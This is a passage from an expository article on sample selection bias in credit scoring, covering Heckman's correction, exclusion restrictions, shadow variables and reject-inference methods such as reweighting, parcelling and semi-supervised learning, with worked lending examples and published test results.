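The method also depends on the normal distribution to supply the right curve. Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions*, recount a 1986 result by Gary Chamberlain. If an analyst leaves the shape of the errors open, and both equations are linear in the same characteristics, no amount of data determines the coefficients β, because λ could then be a straight line that nothing would distinguish from x′β. An exclusion restriction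 removes this ambiguity by fixing one of the coefficients at zero.

Even with an instrument, the correction can get the average outcome wrong when the errors are not normal. Toomet and Henningsen repeated their exercise with strongly skewed errors in a model with two outcome equations, one for the selected cases and one for the others. With an instrument, the estimated slope of one equation was 0.92, close to its true value of 1, but the estimated intercept was −0.71, with a standard error of 0.04, when the true value was zero. The intercept sets the average level of the outcome, which for a lender means the overall profit or default rate of its applicants. The normal model made the same kind of error in the two-officer example, where it put the band's default rate at 32% instead of 25%.

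### The dispute over using the correction anyway

Economists argued about this in the 1980s. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, name Hay and Olsen, Duan and colleagues, and Manning and colleagues as the main participants. One alternative to Heckman's method is the two-part model, which fits a probit for selection and an ordinary regression on the selected cases, with no correction linking them. Its estimates are biased if ρ isn't zero, but they vary less from sample to sample than Heckman's when λ is nearly linear.

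Patrick Puhani surveyed the simulation studies that grew out of this dispute in a working paper, *Foul or Fair?* (1997), and then in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (2000). Puhani recommends checking for collinearity, or how closely λ follows a combination of the other variables, before choosing a method. If collinearity is not a problem, maximum likelihood is best and the two-step method gives reasonable results. If it is a problem, Puhani considers ordinary regression on the selected cases the most robust of the simple methods.

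In 1996, Leung and Yu proposed a rule of thumb that Heckman's method is usable without an instrument if the condition number is below 20. The condition number is a standard measure of how far small changes in the data can move a regression's coefficients. Bushway and colleagues report the econometrician Francis Vella's objection that Leung and Yu tested their rule on simulated data with normal errors, so it cannot warn an analyst whose errors are not normal. A low condition number means that λ is curved enough to separate from x′β, but the curve may still be the wrong one.

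Many researchers applied the correction without an exclusion restriction. Bushway and colleagues found 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of it, and 21 had no such restriction. Some authors took a small difference between corrected and uncorrected results as a sign that selection had done little harm, but the correction may just as well have failed to detect it, as Bushway and colleagues point out. The problem also affects yes-or-no outcomes such as default. Bushway and colleagues mention a study of traffic stops whose joint probit model did not converge because it had no excluded variable.

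They would rather researchers report the uncorrected model and admit the problem than apply the correction mechanically. They also demonstrate a method by Stolzenberg and Relles that calculates how large the bias would be for any assumed ρ. In 148,890 Pennsylvania criminal cases, a ρ of 0.5 would bias the estimated effect of being male on sentence length by about 1.5 months, and the effect of being Black by about 0.7 months. The method does not estimate ρ, but it shows which findings could survive a moderate amount of selection.

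### Identification from a curved acceptance rule

Recent work has found conditions under which an analyst needs neither the instrument nor the normal distribution. Pan and Zhang, and independently Kim and Lee, assume that the outcome equation is linear and that selection bias depends on an applicant's characteristics only through the probability of acceptance. Accepted applicants with the same probability then have the same bias, so any difference in their average outcomes must come from their recorded characteristics.

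Suppose a lender records income and debt. One more unit of income raises expected profit by 0.5, and one more unit of debt lowers it by 0.3. If one unit of income offsets one unit of debt in the acceptance rule, applicants with the same chance of acceptance differ by equal amounts in both. Comparing them shows that one more unit of each adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to expected profit. The lender learns the sum of the two effects but cannot separate them, and more data of the same kind would not help. Now suppose the rule counts each unit of debt double above some level of debt. Among applicants above that level, two more units of income offset one more unit of debt, and comparing them gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. The lender then has two equations for two unknowns and can recover 0.5 and −0.3.

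Kim and Lee prove that this works if at least one characteristic is continuous and the acceptance probability is not just a function of one weighted sum of the characteristics. If there is only one characteristic and it is continuous, the probability must take the same value at two different points, so it cannot rise throughout or fall throughout. Pan and Zhang require similar conditions. In both papers, the nonlinear part of the acceptance rule takes the place of the instrument.

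An analyst can check from the decisions whether the acceptance rule is curved, but the assumption that the outcome equation is linear is untested. It is doubtful in lending, because a lender that penalises high debt heavily may have a good reason to. If each unit of debt above the threshold lowers profit by 0.6 instead of 0.3, the second comparison gives 0.4, and solving the two equations as before puts the effect of income at 0.2 and the effect of debt at zero. By assuming linearity, the analyst has in effect assumed an exclusion restriction, that the kink in the acceptance rule does not also appear in repayment.

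The method also cannot separate the intercept from the selection bias, so Kim and Lee set the intercept to zero. A lender could learn how profit changes with income but not how profitable its rejected applicants would have been on average. When Kim and Lee applied the method to racial and gender wage gaps in the US, their estimates often fell outside the range that Honoré and Hu's method allowed. That method also requires neither an excluded variable nor normal errors, but it assumes a linear selection equation and produces only a range of values. The same data can therefore support conflicting answers, depending on which part of the model the analyst assumes is linear.

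### Why flexible models need an instrument more

Modern credit models often use neural networks or decision trees because they can fit outcome equations of almost any shape. This flexibility removes the linearity that identification by functional form needs. Without an instrument, ρσλ is a function of x, so a flexible f can absorb it. A network that learns f(x) + ρσλ as its outcome equation, with ρ set to zero, predicts the average outcomes of accepted applicants as well as the true model does. The only remaining evidence about ρ is the shape of the errors. Under the normal model, if ρ is not zero, selection skews the errors and narrows them more as acceptance becomes rarer. With an instrument, applicants with the same x can have different values of λ, and no function of x can account for the resulting differences in their average outcomes.

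Howe's simulation, in which reweighting made predictions worse, measured how much the exclusion restriction matters. Each case had one characteristic x, spread evenly between −3 and 3. The outcome was sin(1.5x) + 0.5x plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95% at low x to about 5% at high x. In one version, a random variable z also affected selection but not the outcome. In the other, z had no effect on selection, so there was no instrument. Howe set the correlation between the selection and outcome errors at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 and ran each combination with eight random seeds. Coverage is again the share of outcomes inside the 90% prediction intervals in the region where selection was unlikely. At a correlation of 0.9, the results were as follows.

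| Method | Coverage with an instrument | Coverage without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of uncorrected neural networks | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step Heckman correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman correction by joint maximum likelihood | 89.1% | 84.7% |

Even the uncorrected networks did better in the version with an instrument, probably because z made some decisions independent of the outcome and so weakened the selection effect. To check that the gain came from modelling the correlation, Howe trained a network with the same architecture as the Heckman version but with ρ fixed at zero. This network's coverage was 69.3%.

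The 84.7% coverage in the last row is misleading. Without an instrument, the joint likelihood estimated ρ at 0.14 instead of 0.9, and its average prediction in this region was off by 0.58, more than one standard deviation of the error. Its intervals contained the outcome fairly often only because the predictions of the networks in the ensemble differed, which made the intervals wide. The two-step method was off by 0.78 and had narrower intervals, so its failure was visible. With the instrument, its average error was 0.002. A lender that tested only coverage could mistake the joint method's result for a successful correction. On real loans, it could not test coverage for rejected applicants because it would not have their outcomes.

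Howe also hid outcomes in two real data sets, on California house prices and wine quality, using an artificial selection rule that included an instrument. In the regions with few visible outcomes, the two-step correction had the lowest calibration error of the methods that had only the selected data, at 0.051 against 0.201 for the uncorrected ensemble on house prices and 0.138 against 0.223 on wine. But no method reached 90% coverage in those regions. Results were erratic when Howe fitted the classic model, without an instrument, to published scores of machine-learning systems, where researchers choose which test results to report. In 8 of 13 fits the estimate of ρ hit the limit of 1 or −1, and the other five differed in sign.

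Newer machine-learning methods have not removed the need for an exclusion restriction. Dolgikh and Potanin's estimators allow flexible functions in both equations and do not assume normal errors, but they still assume there are excluded variables that, given the other characteristics, are independent of the unrecorded causes of both selection and outcome.

### Letting an algorithm choose the excluded variable

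Lenders record many characteristics and have little theory about which ones to exclude from the outcome equation, so an algorithm that makes the choice would be useful. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, propose one called Heckman-FA. It puts all the characteristics in the selection equation and learns, for each one, the probability that it also belongs in the outcome equation.

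1. The algorithm repeatedly draws a set of characteristics for the outcome equation, runs the two-step correction, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the prediction error on cases with known outcomes.
2. It then draws 1,000 sets from the learned probabilities and estimates ρ for each.
3. It discards sets whose ρ falls outside a range chosen by the user, and keeps the remaining set with the best fit to the known outcomes, adjusted for the number of characteristics.

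Mai and Wu tested this by predicting violent crime in 1,994 US communities and a risk score for 5,278 Florida defendants. They hid some of the training outcomes themselves, so they could compare predictions with the truth. On test cases, Heckman-FA had a lower mean squared error than an uncorrected regression, by 7% in the crime data (0.0203 against 0.0218) and 2.5% in the defendant data (0.2504 against 0.2568). But the uncorrected regression used only the characteristics that Heckman-FA had chosen for its own outcome equation. A lender without a correction could use every available characteristic, and the comparison does not show whether that would have predicted as well as Heckman-FA.

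More basically, a good fit to accepted cases cannot show that a variable has no effect on the outcome. If the algorithm wrongly drops a variable from the outcome equation, λ can stand in for it, because λ depends on that variable through the selection equation. In the earlier example, strong, middling and weak applicants have true mean profits of 1.00, 0.50 and 0. Even with no selection on unrecorded information (ρ = 0), omitting applicant quality from the outcome equation and regressing profit on λ alone gives λ a coefficient of about −0.85. The analyst would conclude that there was strong selection on unrecorded information when there was none.

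Heckman-FA's restriction on ρ does not protect against this error. Mai and Wu advise users to choose a range that excludes zero, because a ρ of zero would mean that outcomes are MAR. They used 0.01 to 0.1 for the crime data and 0.3 to 0.5 for the defendants. The algorithm therefore cannot return a result of no selection effect, and it favours exclusions that produce the ρ its user expected. If the user has good outside knowledge of ρ, that knowledge takes the place of the instrument. Otherwise the procedure searches for a model that fits accepted applicants well, and many wrong models also fit them well.

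### The shadow variable

A shadow variable is the reverse of an instrument. It predicts the outcome but does not affect acceptance once the outcome and the other characteristics are given. An instrument helps because it produces different acceptance rates among similar applicants, whereas a shadow variable contains information about the outcomes of rejected applicants, if the lender can record it for them too.

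Suppose the lender in the first example, with one officer and 400 low-income applicants, later obtains records of late phone bills for everyone who applied. The officer did not see these records. Late bills appear for 13 of the 26 accepted borrowers who defaulted (half), 29 of the 174 who repaid (one in six), and 58 of the 200 rejected applicants.

If we assume that late bills are as common among rejected would-be defaulters as among accepted defaulters, and likewise for those who repay, the number of rejected applicants with late bills should be D/2 + (200 − D)/6, where D is the number who would have defaulted. Setting this equal to 58 gives D = 74, or 37%, which is the true rate. The lender has recovered the missing default rate without a second officer or any additional loans.

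| | Instrument | Shadow variable |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Which officer the lottery assigned | Late phone bills that the officer never saw |
| Related to | Acceptance | The outcome |
| What the lender can check | Whether acceptance rates differ between officers | Whether late bills predict default among accepted applicants |
| What it has to assume | The officer has no effect on repayment | Among applicants with the same outcome and the same other characteristics, those with late bills are as likely to be accepted as those without |

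The estimate can be wrong even though the officer didn't see the phone bills. The officer did learn about each applicant's employer, and people without a steady job may have late bills more often even if they would repay the loan. Most of the rejected applicants have no steady job. If 60% of the rejected would-be defaulters and 25% of the other rejected applicants had late bills, the lender would count 76 people with late bills among the 200, and the same equation would give D = 128, a default rate of 64% instead of 37%. The accepted borrowers' records would be the same in both cases.

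## What common reject-inference methods assume about rejected applicants

Few lenders have a valid instrument or shadow variable, but they do have the applications of everyone they rejected and the repayment records of everyone they accepted. The credit industry built most of its reject-inference methods around these data. Each method implies a value for p₀(x), the default rate that rejected applicants with characteristics x would have had if accepted, though this value is rarely stated.

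The table shows the main methods applied to the low-income band of the first example, where the lender accepted 200 of 400 applicants and 26 of the 200 defaulted. The true default rate is 37% among the rejected applicants and 25% in the whole band. The last row covers the case where other lenders gave loans to 80 of the rejected applicants.

| Method | What happens to the 200 rejected applicants | Default rate for the band |
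|---|---|---|
| Ignoring rejects | The lender leaves them out | 13% |
| Reweighting | Each accepted applicant counts twice in their place | 13% |
| Fuzzy augmentation | Each enters as 0.13 of a default and 0.87 of a repayment | 13% |
| Labelling with a cut-off at 50% | All count as repaid | 6.5% |
| Labelling with a cut-off at 10% | All count as defaults | 56.5% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 1.15 | 15% count as defaults | 14% |
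| Parcelling with a factor of 2.85 | 37% count as defaults | 25% |
| Matching to other lenders' records | 32.5% count as defaults | 23% |

### Leaving the rejected applicants out

Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, translated six common methods into assumptions about missing data. They begin with ignoring the rejected applicants, which turns out to be a method with assumptions of its own. If outcomes are MAR, the log-likelihood of the lender's whole file, rejected applicants included, splits into two sums:

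Σ (accepted) log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + Σ (all applicants) log P(sᵢ | xᵢ; φ)

Here θ holds the scorecard's coefficients and φ describes how the lender decides whom to accept. Rejected applicants appear only in the sum that contains φ, so dropping them leaves the estimate of θ unchanged, as long as θ and φ have no parameters in common. Statisticians call missing data of this kind ignorable.

If the logistic regression also has the right form, its coefficients approach the true ones as loans accumulate, even if the accepted applicants are mostly safe, because the lender's choices affect how many loans it sees at each value of x but not the default rate there. This argument covers models that estimate P(Y | X) directly. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that decision trees can be biased even under MAR.

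The model's form matters because, if it is wrong, the model fits best where it has the most data. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in three income bands, with true default rates of 4%, 10% and 40%. It accepts everyone in the upper two bands and a random one in 20 from the lowest. A logistic regression that codes the bands as 0, 1 and 2 wrongly assumes that the odds of default rise by the same factor at each step. Trained on the accepted loans, nearly all of which are in the upper two bands, the regression predicts a default rate of about 30% for the lowest band. Trained on outcomes for all applicants, it would predict 39%, but its predictions for the other two bands would be slightly worse.

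Reweighting, also known as augmentation, is a remedy for this problem. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Fit a model that predicts acceptance from the characteristics of all applicants.
2. Sort applicants into bands by their score on that model.
3. Weight each accepted applicant by (A + R)/A, where A and R are the numbers of accepted and rejected applicants in the band.
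4. Fit the default model to the weighted loans.

In the three-band example, each loan in the lowest band gets a weight of 20, and the regression's prediction for that band rises from 30% to 39%. This reweighting assumes that, within each score band, rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted ones, so it cannot correct the 13% in the officer's low-income band.

Reweighting also needs overlap. Ehrhardt and colleagues give the example of jobless applicants, whom a lender may never finance, leaving it no loans to such applicants to reweight. In their simulation of a logistic regression of the wrong form with a strict cut-off, which rules out overlap, reweighting did much worse than ignoring the rejected applicants.

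### Filling in outcomes from the accepted-only model

Fuzzy augmentation adds rejected applicants to the training data. The lender fits a model to its accepted loans and uses it to predict each rejected applicant's chance of default. The lender then enters each rejected applicant twice, once as a default and once as a repayment, weighted by the predicted probability of each outcome, and refits the model to all applicants, accepted and rejected.

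Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that for logistic regression the second fit always gives the same coefficients as the first. The coefficients of a logistic regression solve an equation, which for the enlarged file is

Σ (accepted) (yᵢ − pᵢ(θ)) xᵢ + Σ (rejected) (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ(θ)) xᵢ = 0,

where pᵢ(θ) is the predicted chance of default and p̂ᵢ is the value that the lender filled in. The accepted-only coefficients make the accepted sum zero, because that is how the lender found them. They make the rejected sum zero as well, because they produced the p̂ᵢ. The only change is that the software now counts 1,000 outcomes when the lender has seen 800, so the estimates look more precise than they are.

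The same proof applies to "Twins", an in-house method at the French lender Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance that feeds the scores from a default model and an acceptance model into a third regression. Both scores are weighted sums of the same characteristics, so the regression produces another weighted sum of them, and the best one is again the accepted-only scorecard.

*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) implements a different procedure that is also called fuzzy augmentation, in which the weight on default is the applicant's probability of rejection. In the low-income band that probability is 50%, so the 200 rejected applicants would count as 100 defaults and the band's default rate would be 31.5%. This is closer to the true rate than 13%, but only by coincidence. If the officer had rejected 80% of the band, the method would assume that 80% of the rejected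 applicants would default.

Labelling by a cut-off, which some authors call reclassification or extrapolation, replaces the probabilities with definite outcomes. Rejected applicants whose predicted risk is above the cut-off count as defaults, and the rest count as repayments. The lender may repeat the process with each new model until the labels stop changing. *Reject inference applied to logistic regression for credit scoring* (1993) adapted this iterative procedure to logistic regression.

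In the low-income band all rejected applicants have the same predicted risk, so the cut-off gives them all the same label. The result is therefore either 6.5% or 56.5%, the lowest and highest rates that the lender's file allows. With more varied applicants the error is less extreme, but it remains. Ehrhardt and colleagues drew 10,000 cases with one characteristic and rejected those with less than a 30% predicted chance of repaying. A model fitted only to the accepted cases nearly matched one fitted to all the outcomes. When the rejected cases were labelled and added, the model's probabilities were too close to 0 and 1, because it was fitted to applicants with, say, a 25% chance of repaying as if they were certain to default. More data labelled in the same way would not correct this error.

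Defaults are rare in consumer credit, at 2% to 6% of loans in the three portfolios that Ehrhardt and colleagues studied. A 50% cut-off therefore labels most rejected applicants as good customers, the opposite of what the lender believed when it rejected them.

### Supplying a higher default rate

Parcelling allows p₀(x) to differ from p₁(x). The lender divides applicants into bands by predicted risk, finds the default rate of the accepted applicants in each band, and multiplies it by a factor, usually above 1. It then labels the resulting share of the band's rejected applicants as defaults, choosing them at random, and fits a new model. Some versions instead give each rejected applicant fractional weights. The factor often rises with predicted risk, on the view that staff who reject weak applications have seen something that is not in the file.

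For the low-income band, the estimate is 6.5% plus 6.5% times the factor. Ehrhardt and colleagues used a factor of 1.15 in their simulations, a common in-house choice that would barely change the estimate. A factor of 4 would raise it to 32.5%. The true rate requires a factor of 37/13, or about 2.85, which the lender could work out only if it already knew that 37% of the rejected applicants would default. The lender can't use anything in its file to confirm or refute its choice. One program, announced in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2002), made this choice explicit with a setting for how far the user trusted the previous selection process.

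The factor might even need to be below 1. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that the applicants with no outcome include people the lender accepted who went elsewhere, perhaps because they had a better offer. These people may be safer than those who took the loan.

*Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring* (2012) handles the same unknown more formally. It assumes MNAR outcomes and models the probability that an outcome is missing. The "bound" step finds the lowest and highest estimates that the missing outcomes allow, 6.5% and 56.5% in the example, and the "collapse" step combines them into one weighted average. The weights depend on the assumed pattern of missing outcomes. To arrive at 25%, they would have to be 63% on the lower bound and 37% on the upper one, so the analyst again needs to know the rejected applicants' default rate.

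### Records from other lenders

A lender can also check whether rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid. A credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders, may have a record of this. Crook and Banasik report that Ash and Meester used such records for business leases. At every approval rate, their predicted share of bad leases was much closer to the actual share than the prediction of a model trained only on accepted applicants.

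These records add information, but other lenders also choose their customers. Suppose the 80 rejected applicants who get loans elsewhere include all 20 with a steady employer and 60 of the 180 without one. They would have 2 + 24 = 26 defaults, a rate of 32.5%. Applying that rate to all 200 gives 65 defaults among the rejected applicants and a rate of about 23% for the band. This removes most of the error, and the rest comes from the other lenders' screening. The method also assumes that people would have repaid this lender's loan as they repaid the other one, which may have been smaller or cheaper.

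Henley's 1995 thesis, *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, which uses data from a British mail-order company, proposes a related source of information called foresight data, meaning events that happen after the application, such as a court judgment for another debt. The lender cannot use these events to score new applicants, because they haven't happened yet, but it can use them to estimate how past rejected applicants would have behaved. They resemble the late phone bills in the shadow-variable example, except that a loan may itself make a later judgment on other debts more likely. If it does, judgments will be more common among accepted defaulters than among rejected applicants who would have defaulted, and the calculation will understate the rejected applicants' risk.

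Many lenders cannot use bureau data, which may be too expensive or may not exist. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that French lenders have no such source.

### What the rejected applicants' files can show

Henley's thesis builds on his earlier paper with David Hand, *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). Hand and Henley sort the methods into three classes: those that extrapolate from accepted applicants, those that use the distribution of rejected applicants' characteristics, and those that use supplementary information. They conclude that the distribution of rejected applicants' characteristics cannot help unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

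A scorecard describes how default depends on applicants' characteristics, and an application with no repayment outcome gives no information about that relationship. If the lender found another 2,000 rejected low-income applications, it would learn that the low-income band was larger and that it had rejected a larger share of it, but it would learn nothing about how those applicants would have repaid.

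Assumptions about what defaulters look like can make the rejected applicants' files informative, as they did in the phone-bill example. Henley calls the general approach mixture decomposition, because it treats the rejected applicants as a mixture of would-be defaulters and would-be repayers and estimates the proportions. The result is only as accurate as the assumed description of each group.

Another option is to add assumptions about how the lender decides, as Heckman's model does. But Ehrhardt and colleagues cite a theorem by Molenberghs and colleagues that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits the observed data equally well, so a good fit cannot justify those assumptions.

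### The machine-learning versions

Since about 2010, researchers have used semi-supervised learning for reject inference, training models on labelled and unlabelled cases together. The simplest kind, self-learning, trains a model on accepted loans, labels the rejected applicants about whom the model is most confident, adds them to the training data, retrains, and repeats. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, note that this assumes accepted and rejected applicants come from the same distribution. When they don't, early mistakes carry over into later rounds.

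Their version first discards the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, because the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and those most like the accepted ones, because they would add little. A simple logistic regression then assigns the labels, and a more powerful method trains the final scorecard. The user also sets an imbalance parameter. With a value of 2, the first round labels two rejected applicants as defaulters for each one it labels as a repayer. Like parcelling's factor, this parameter is an outside assumption about rejected applicants, and everything else comes from the accepted-only model. The same research group later developed a "bias-aware" version.

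Deep generative models instead learn how applicants' characteristics and outcomes arise together. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) does this with neural networks and hidden variables that follow a mixture of bell curves. For a rejected applicant, the training objective includes a term for each of the two possible outcomes, weighted by the model's current estimate of that outcome's probability. Rejected applications affect the scorecard because they help the model learn how characteristics cluster.

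This is a flexible form of mixture decomposition. It adds information if defaulters and repayers form the kinds of clusters the model assumes, and if the same description holds for accepted and rejected applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues tested a much simpler generative model. It beat logistic regression at high rejection rates when the simulated characteristics did follow bell curves, but was slightly worse on real portfolios with few simulated rejections. With income as the only characteristic, a generative model has no clusters to find, and its estimate for the low-income band remains 13%.

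Another approach learns from the lender's decisions. *RMT-Net* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) links two neural networks, one that predicts rejection and one that predicts default. Every applicant has a label for rejection, but only approved applicants have one for default. A gate controls how much information passes from the rejection network to the default network, based on the applicant's probability of rejection. Liu and colleagues prove that rejection and default are positively correlated if rejected applicants default more often than approved ones. The theorem doesn't give the size of the correlation, and a lender can't check the premise from its own loans.

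Past decisions can reflect information about risk that an officer or an earlier scorecard used but that the repayment records lack. But RMT-Net learns how to use those decisions from approved loans, and these can be misleading. In the earlier probit example, all applicants were equally risky, but the group least likely to be accepted had the lowest default rate in the lender's files. A network trained on those loans would treat a high probability of rejection as a sign of low risk.

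RMT-Net's largest gains came in tests that did not have this problem. Liu and colleagues took data on approved loans, trained a logistic scorecard on a random third of them, and used it to "reject" the three-quarters of the rest that it scored as riskiest. Rejection therefore depended only on recorded characteristics. Because the scorecard was trained on outcomes from an unselected sample of these borrowers, a network that learned to predict rejection was also learning indirectly from those outcomes. RMT-Net outperformed the other methods in these tests, but a real lender's past decisions may be less informative about outcomes.

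Ribeiro and Raimundo's method, confident inlier extrapolation, labels rejected applicants more selectively. In each round, it uses an outlier detector to find rejected applicants who resemble known defaulters or known repayers, then adds those with the most confident classifier predictions to the training data. The user sets the proportion of defaulters among those added. Ribeiro and Raimundo tuned this manually, choosing 7% for one data set and 20% for the other.

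Checking for outliers guards against extrapolating to unfamiliar kinds of people (an overlap problem), but not against outcomes that are missing not at random (MNAR). The 200 rejected low-income applicants have the same files as the 200 accepted ones, so none of them would look like outliers, and the classifier would still have no information about their employers.

Ribeiro and Raimundo tested the method on LendingClub data from 2009 to 2012. On accepted loans, the accepted-only model ranked borrowers by risk better than the reject-inference methods in most years. The new method usually did best on a measure derived from kickout, which Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues introduced. Kickout compares the people a lender would accept before and after reject inference. A method scores higher for removing known defaulters and lower for removing known repayers. The score doesn't reflect whether the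 rejected applicants who replace them would repay, because that is unknown, so a method could score well by replacing known defaulters with applicants who would also default.

### Why lenders use these methods anyway

Lenders cannot avoid making assumptions about the applicants they rejected. Even a lender that sets next year's cut-off from accepted loans alone assumes that its staff's unrecorded judgements were worthless. Henley notes that scorecards become less accurate as the applicant population and the economy change, and that a lender may want to know how many good customers it is turning away. Ribeiro and Raimundo, drawing on a practitioners' manual by Naeem Siddiqi, write that reject inference can give a more realistic default rate for all applicants and help to correct past decisions that shut out marginalised groups.

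In the low-income band, even a rough guess is better than that assumption, because parcelling with any factor between 1 and about 4.7 gives an estimate closer to the true 25% than the 13% from ignoring the rejected applicants. But if the officer had chosen at random among applicants with the same file, and the true rate were 13%, every factor above 1 would make the estimate worse. A factor of 2, for example, would raise it to 19.5%. The case for parcelling therefore depends on whether the lender has good reason to think its staff screened well, and roughly how well.

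Tom (2023), who is sceptical of reject inference, argues in *Reject Inference Fallacies* that a model built on approved applicants provides no new information about rejected ones but already extrapolates to them quite well. Ehrhardt and colleagues advise lenders that use logistic regression to use only data from the loans they made, unless they have substantial information about the rejected applicants or how the lender chose whom to accept. They also mention a practical objection to parcelling, that a bank's auditors and model validators may ask where the factor came from.

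## Tests on loans where the rejected applicants' outcomes were known

To find out whether a correction improves a scorecard, a researcher needs to know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Few data sets contain this information. Kozodoi and colleagues list 28 earlier studies of reject inference in credit scoring, of which seven had a test sample that represented all applicants. Four of those seven used the same data from one British lender.

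### Early studies that tested on accepted borrowers

Researchers applied selection models to credit long before they had data on rejected applicants' outcomes. In *An econometric analysis of the bank credit scoring problem* (1989), Boyes, Hoffman and Low used a version of Heckman's model with 42 variables, but they had no representative sample to test it on. In 1998 Greene applied the probit with selection to American Express card applications from one month of 1988. *On Lasso and adaptive Lasso for non-random sample in credit scoring* (Ogundimu, 2024) reports that 10,499 of the 13,444 applicants received a card and that 996 of the cardholders defaulted, meaning that they skipped payments for six months. Greene concluded that the corrected model separated defaulters from repayers better than a model fitted to cardholders alone.

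But the other 2,945 applicants never received a card, so their outcomes could not enter the comparison. The probit with selection predicts default for a cardholder with Φ₂(x′β, w′γ, ρ)/Φ(w′γ), but the company needs Φ(x′β) for a new applicant. A model can be right about the first quantity and wrong about the second. For instance, the three values of ρ that fitted the loan officer's file would score equally in a test on accepted loans, although they imply very different default rates for the whole low-income band. Ogundimu's tests of a method that selects variables for the two equations also use the first quantity.

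### A lender that accepted almost everyone

In 1997 a British lender accepted almost everyone who applied for one of its credit products during a fixed period, so that it would have a database with no missing outcomes. It would normally have accepted about two-thirds of them, and it recorded which ones. John Banasik and Jonathan Crook of the University of Edinburgh used these data in a series of papers, the first with Lyn Thomas. Of the 12,208 applicants, about 35% defaulted, meaning that the lender transferred their accounts for debt recovery within 12 months.

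At the lender's usual cut-off, training a model without the applicants the lender would have rejected barely worsened its predictions. Crook and Banasik compared models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Tested on all kinds of applicants, a model trained on those the lender would normally have accepted had an AUC of 0.782, and a model trained on everyone had 0.784. The difference was probably small because nearly 30% of the normally accepted applicants defaulted, so their records contained plenty of information about bad borrowers.

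The researchers therefore invented stricter acceptance rules:

1. They fitted a repayment model to the 2,540 Scottish applicants, using 16 variables. It played the part of the lender's old scorecard.
2. They used it to score the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales, and sorted these into five bands of equal size. The default rate rose from 11% in the safest band to 55% in the riskiest.
3. They treated the safest band as accepted and the rest as rejected, then the safest two bands, and so on, which gave acceptance rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
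4. At each rate they trained new models on two-thirds of the accepted applicants. They tested them on 3,222 people from all five bands, including those the invented rule rejected.

*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) used this design to compare reweighting, the probit with selection, and a combination of the two. Four variables appeared only in the acceptance equation: time at the present address, time since the last county court judgment for debt, and two credit bureau variables whose content is confidential. Another 12, such as age and type of accommodation, appeared in both equations, and 14, such as occupation, appeared only in the repayment equation.

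The researchers chose these lists mainly by stepwise regression, which drops variables that add little to the fit, then removed a few weak variables from one list or the other to make the lists more distinct. They did not argue that the four excluded variables have no effect on repayment. That would be hard to argue for one of them, a court judgment over an unpaid debt, so the four are doubtful instruments.

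The table gives the AUC on all kinds of applicants. A probit trained on everyone reached 0.805.

| Share accepted | Accepted-only probit | Probit with selection | Reweighted logistic regression | Reweighted probit with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.750 |
| 40% | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| 60% | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| 80% | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 |

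Using a probit with selection made no difference at any acceptance rate. The accepted-only model lost about 0.02 when the lender accepted 20% of applicants and almost nothing when it accepted 80%. The probit's estimates of ρ were −0.03, −0.06, −0.10 and −0.01, none of them significantly different from zero. The 2003 paper with Thomas, *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, had found a slight improvement, which became imperceptible in the revised experiment. Ogundimu inaccurately counts the 2007 paper among the studies in which selection models performed better, although Banasik and Crook describe the benefit as negligible.

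The probit with selection can help only when the acceptance decision used information that affects default and appears in neither equation, such as the reasons for a manual override. Suppose instead that a lender follows a scorecard exactly, and the analyst leaves one of its variables, say court judgments, out of the new repayment model. The outcomes are then missing not at random (MNAR), but the acceptance equation includes everything that determined the decision, so there is no error correlation for the model to detect.

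The invented rule was close to this situation, since a scorecard of recorded variables made every decision. The analysts' acceptance equation coded the variables more coarsely, so it classified only between 84% and 95% of applicants correctly. Banasik and Crook consider this imperfect match a good imitation of arbitrary overrides, but arbitrary overrides contain no extra information about risk.

### Why reweighting made the scorecard worse

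Reweighting reduced the AUC by about 0.05 at a 20% acceptance rate and by almost 0.09 at 40%. The 20% case shows how this happened. The training data held 1,289 accepted applicants and 5,157 rejected ones. The estimated acceptance equation wrongly predicted that the lender would reject 167 of the accepted applicants. Reweighting used these 167 to represent nearly all the rejected applicants. The 37 with the lowest estimated chance of acceptance represented 4,641 people, about 125 each.

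The 167 accepted applicants were poor stand-ins for the rejected ones. Seventeen of them (10%) defaulted, against 39% of the applicants whom the rule actually rejected. All 167 had scored in the safest fifth on the invented scorecard and looked marginal only because of the error in the estimated equation. Giving their loans large weights would pull a model towards treating weak applications as safe. Banasik and Crook add that reweighting should work best when a lender has accepted many people it would be expected to reject and these people repay badly. Lenders that reject most applicants most need a correction, but they are the least likely to meet these conditions.

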